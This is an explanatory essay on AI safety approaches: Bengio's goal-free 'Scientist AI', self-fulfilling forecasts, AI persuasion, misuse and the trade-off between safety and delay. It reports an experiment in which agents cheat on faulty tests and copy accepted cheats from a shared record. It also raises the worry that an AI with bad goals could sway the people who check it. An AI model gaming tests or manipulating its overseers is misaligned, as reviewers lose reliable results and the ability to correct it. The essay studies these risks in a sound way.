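Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission, and that the record also shows them a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbors, 30% were cheating on the first problem after several rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

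Even if each agent is nearly always honest, a large group is likely to contain one that starts cheating. If each of 256 agents independently has a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one will cheat is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Testing agents one at a time could therefore miss most of the danger.

The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so better training may prevent much of the spread.

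People copy rule-breaking too, and Vaid based the study's predictions on research about human groups. A programmer who showed an AI assistant the same record might also get a cheat back, since the agents in these experiments did little more than read and write code. But in a human group, someone who reads the code can stop the cheat before it enters the record.

### An AI system without goals

Bengio's group wants to remove AI's goals as well as most of its freedom to act. The group's 2025 paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to simple theories that fit the data well. Its inference machine would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to those weights.

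Suppose two equally credible theories explain how a new antibiotic works. One implies that the drug never damages the liver, and the other implies a 40% chance of damage. The Scientist AI should average the two and estimate a 20% chance. A system that settled on the first theory would call the drug safe.

The system would also have to learn from people's writing without adopting their aims or believing everything they say. If a manufacturer writes that its antibiotic is safe, the training data would record that the manufacturer made this claim. The system would then estimate separately whether the claim is true, taking into account that the manufacturer may have made it to sell the drug.

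A Scientist AI would learn only from how well it explained a fixed set of data. Its training would never reward an answer for what happened after somebody used it, whereas a chess program learns to prefer moves that lead to wins. Theories containing a hidden agenda would be at a disadvantage, because the agenda takes extra bits to describe and each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight. Ten extra bits would reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024.

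Researchers could use such a system to rank experiments by how much each would help them choose between theories, and then run the best ones themselves. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI system's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

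Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Its main progress so far is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group whose answers are equally far from the ideal ones, before training favors some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

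The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a plot required the system to misjudge 20 separate steps as safe, and each error had an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But one underlying flaw might cause all 20 errors, which would make dangerous predictors much more common. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the system for causing particular outcomes. Nobody has yet measured either number for a large working system.

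The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper lists requirements for preparing the training data but doesn't provide a finished method for doing so. It also measures safety against what the data support, so the system could miss a hazard without being deceptive if the data contain no evidence of it.

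LawZero now has more money to test the idea. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million. But training a full-scale version from scratch would probably cost billions.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Removing a system's goals doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions, like the forecast that makes a treaty fail. Suppose depositors read an AI forecast of the chance that their bank will fail. If the forecast is 10%, most of them stay calm and the real chance is 10%. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but publishing the second makes the bank almost certain to fail.

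Rewarding accuracy can make this worse. A correct forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. That is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.01 for the alarming one. Developers who kept whichever version of a system scored best in real use would therefore end up with the version whose forecasts cause bank failures. To avoid this, Bengio's group insists on training with fixed data and no feedback from the effects of published answers.

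That removes the reward for causing a bank failure, but the system still has to give one answer or the other. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. This makes the question well defined, though the answer may be less useful. An official planning for an epidemic may want to know how many people would fall ill without a warning, but also needs to know how many will fall ill once people have read one.

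In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead have the system predict the effects of publishing each possible answer. If several answers would come true once published, separate code that people can inspect chooses between them. For the bank, programmers could tell this code to pick the least harmful forecast. The choice is harder for an election forecast that discourages one party's voters, because any rule would favor somebody and give whoever wrote it influence over the result.

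### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and including the results in the next question. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and says that preventing it would take laws and security measures as well as technical safeguards.

Some critics therefore doubt that predictors and agents are as distinct as the paper suggests. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader pointed out that a program trained to grade chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it rates highest. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a worry like Armstrong's, that the system's plan for curing cancer might include building an agent.

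Another participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that a powerful agent is worrying because it adjusts its outputs to bring about a particular result, even if people try to prevent it. A predictor's answer should depend only on what is true, however people intend to use it. This seems right for a predictor that works as designed, and it is an advantage over an agent that resists correction. But it offers much less protection if the user wants to build an agent.

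LawZero itself now plans to build an agent. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and that an honest predictor could be turned into one with similar safety guarantees. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, and the agent would use those estimates to choose its actions. If this works, a goal-free predictor might be most valuable as a component of safer agents. Critics mentioned in Wiblin's summary worry that AI is advancing so fast that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

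### Persuasion by a system that only talks

Today's AI assistants can change people's minds through conversation alone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then an AI system or a person tried to persuade them in a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

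The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

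AI seems to have won largely by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared. A similar limit might be useful for assistants that advise officials, but they would still be as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

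The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the experiments show what a company or government could achieve by secretly giving such instructions to a widely trusted assistant, not that assistants manipulate people unprompted. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with bad goals could influence the people responsible for checking it. An assistant can steer officials through the reasons it gives them, even if they make every final decision.

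### Dangers that need no agent

People can misuse an obedient tool. As Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human*, somebody who wants to make a chemical weapon today has to find skilled chemists and persuade them to commit a serious crime. A capable AI system could provide much of the chemists' knowledge without having to be persuaded. Making the system honest wouldn't help, because accurate answers are useful for making weapons too. Developers can train tools to refuse harmful requests and can limit who uses them, while a ban on agents would mainly force criminals to do more of the work themselves.

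Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power now seems more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent accidental loss of control. A tool-only path offers some protection, because a would-be dictator without capable agents still needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. But AI tools could help a government watch its opponents and influence public opinion. Releasing powerful models to everyone would spread this power but make misuse easier. Aguirre suggests publicly owned AI and assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. Bengio wants countries to agree to share AI's benefits and not to use it to dominate one another.

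Widespread use of one model can also turn a rare error into a disaster. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 2% chance of adopting a harmful treatment. If they decide independently, about 20 will adopt it, and doctors may notice that patients do better elsewhere. If all 1,000 follow the same AI model, there is a 98% chance that none will adopt it and a 2% chance that all will. The average number of errors is the same, but if the shared model is wrong, there may be no unaffected hospitals for comparison. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the language models in Zöller and colleagues' medical study often made the same ones.

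People who rely on tools may also become worse at noticing the tools' errors. In the confirmation tree, two people who are each right 70% of the time can usefully overrule a machine that is right less than 84% of the time. If lack of practice lowers each person's accuracy to 60%, the threshold falls to 69%. A group could have some members regularly work without AI to stay in practice, but it would lose part of the tools' benefit.

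### Weighing safety against delay

The tool-only path is safer overall only if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than slower solutions increase the chance of other catastrophes.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose agents have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and tools have a 1% chance, so x is 2 percentage points. Suppose also that other catastrophes, such as a severe pandemic, have a combined chance of 0.1% a year, and that better technology would halve it. If people with tools developed that technology ten years later than agents would have, y would be 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percentage points. Keeping to tools would then reduce the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points, and it would remain the safer choice unless the delay exceeded 40 years.

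The answer changes easily with the assumptions. If agents had only a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, a ten-year delay would do more harm than good even if tools removed that risk completely. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed about as much, so the two groups could reach opposite conclusions about tools. The delay might also be much shorter than ten years for problems where trials and negotiations take most of the time. If other countries built agents anyway, x would be smaller, but so would y, because people elsewhere could use some of what those agents invented.

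Supporters of caution mostly argue that x is large. Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable. Taken literally, this standard could also rule out delay, if delay raised the risk of an equally deadly disaster by 1%. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

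Aguirre argues that humanity can still build AGI later, and he thinks almost everyone would receive the benefits after waiting. That is doubtful if the wait is long, since roughly 600 million people die each decade, though nobody knows how many of those deaths AI agents could have prevented.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives these people much more weight. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people now alive. For example, if someone expects to live another 40 years, and superintelligence would either kill them immediately or let them live for 1,000 years, the gamble raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of death is below 96% (1 − 40/1,000).

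This simple calculation values the thousandth year of life as much as the first, but many people would prefer 40 fairly safe years to a small chance of a thousand. Bostrom's models allow for such preferences, improvements in safety over time, and differences in quality of life. Under many assumptions, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, whereas Aguirre would stop before reaching AGI.

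Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom says in his post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper does not address how to minimize existential risk from an impersonal point of view. If future generations count equally, a decade's delay matters much less than the possibility that they will never exist. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The benefits Bostrom describes also depend on systems far beyond the agents of 2026, so his argument supports developing superintelligence more than it supports permitting today's agents.

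Individual leaders may accept more risk than is good for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An aging ruler might want a medical breakthrough within ten years, whatever the risk to later generations. Better safety methods might make such a ruler willing to deploy a powerful system sooner, while it was still too dangerous for everyone else.
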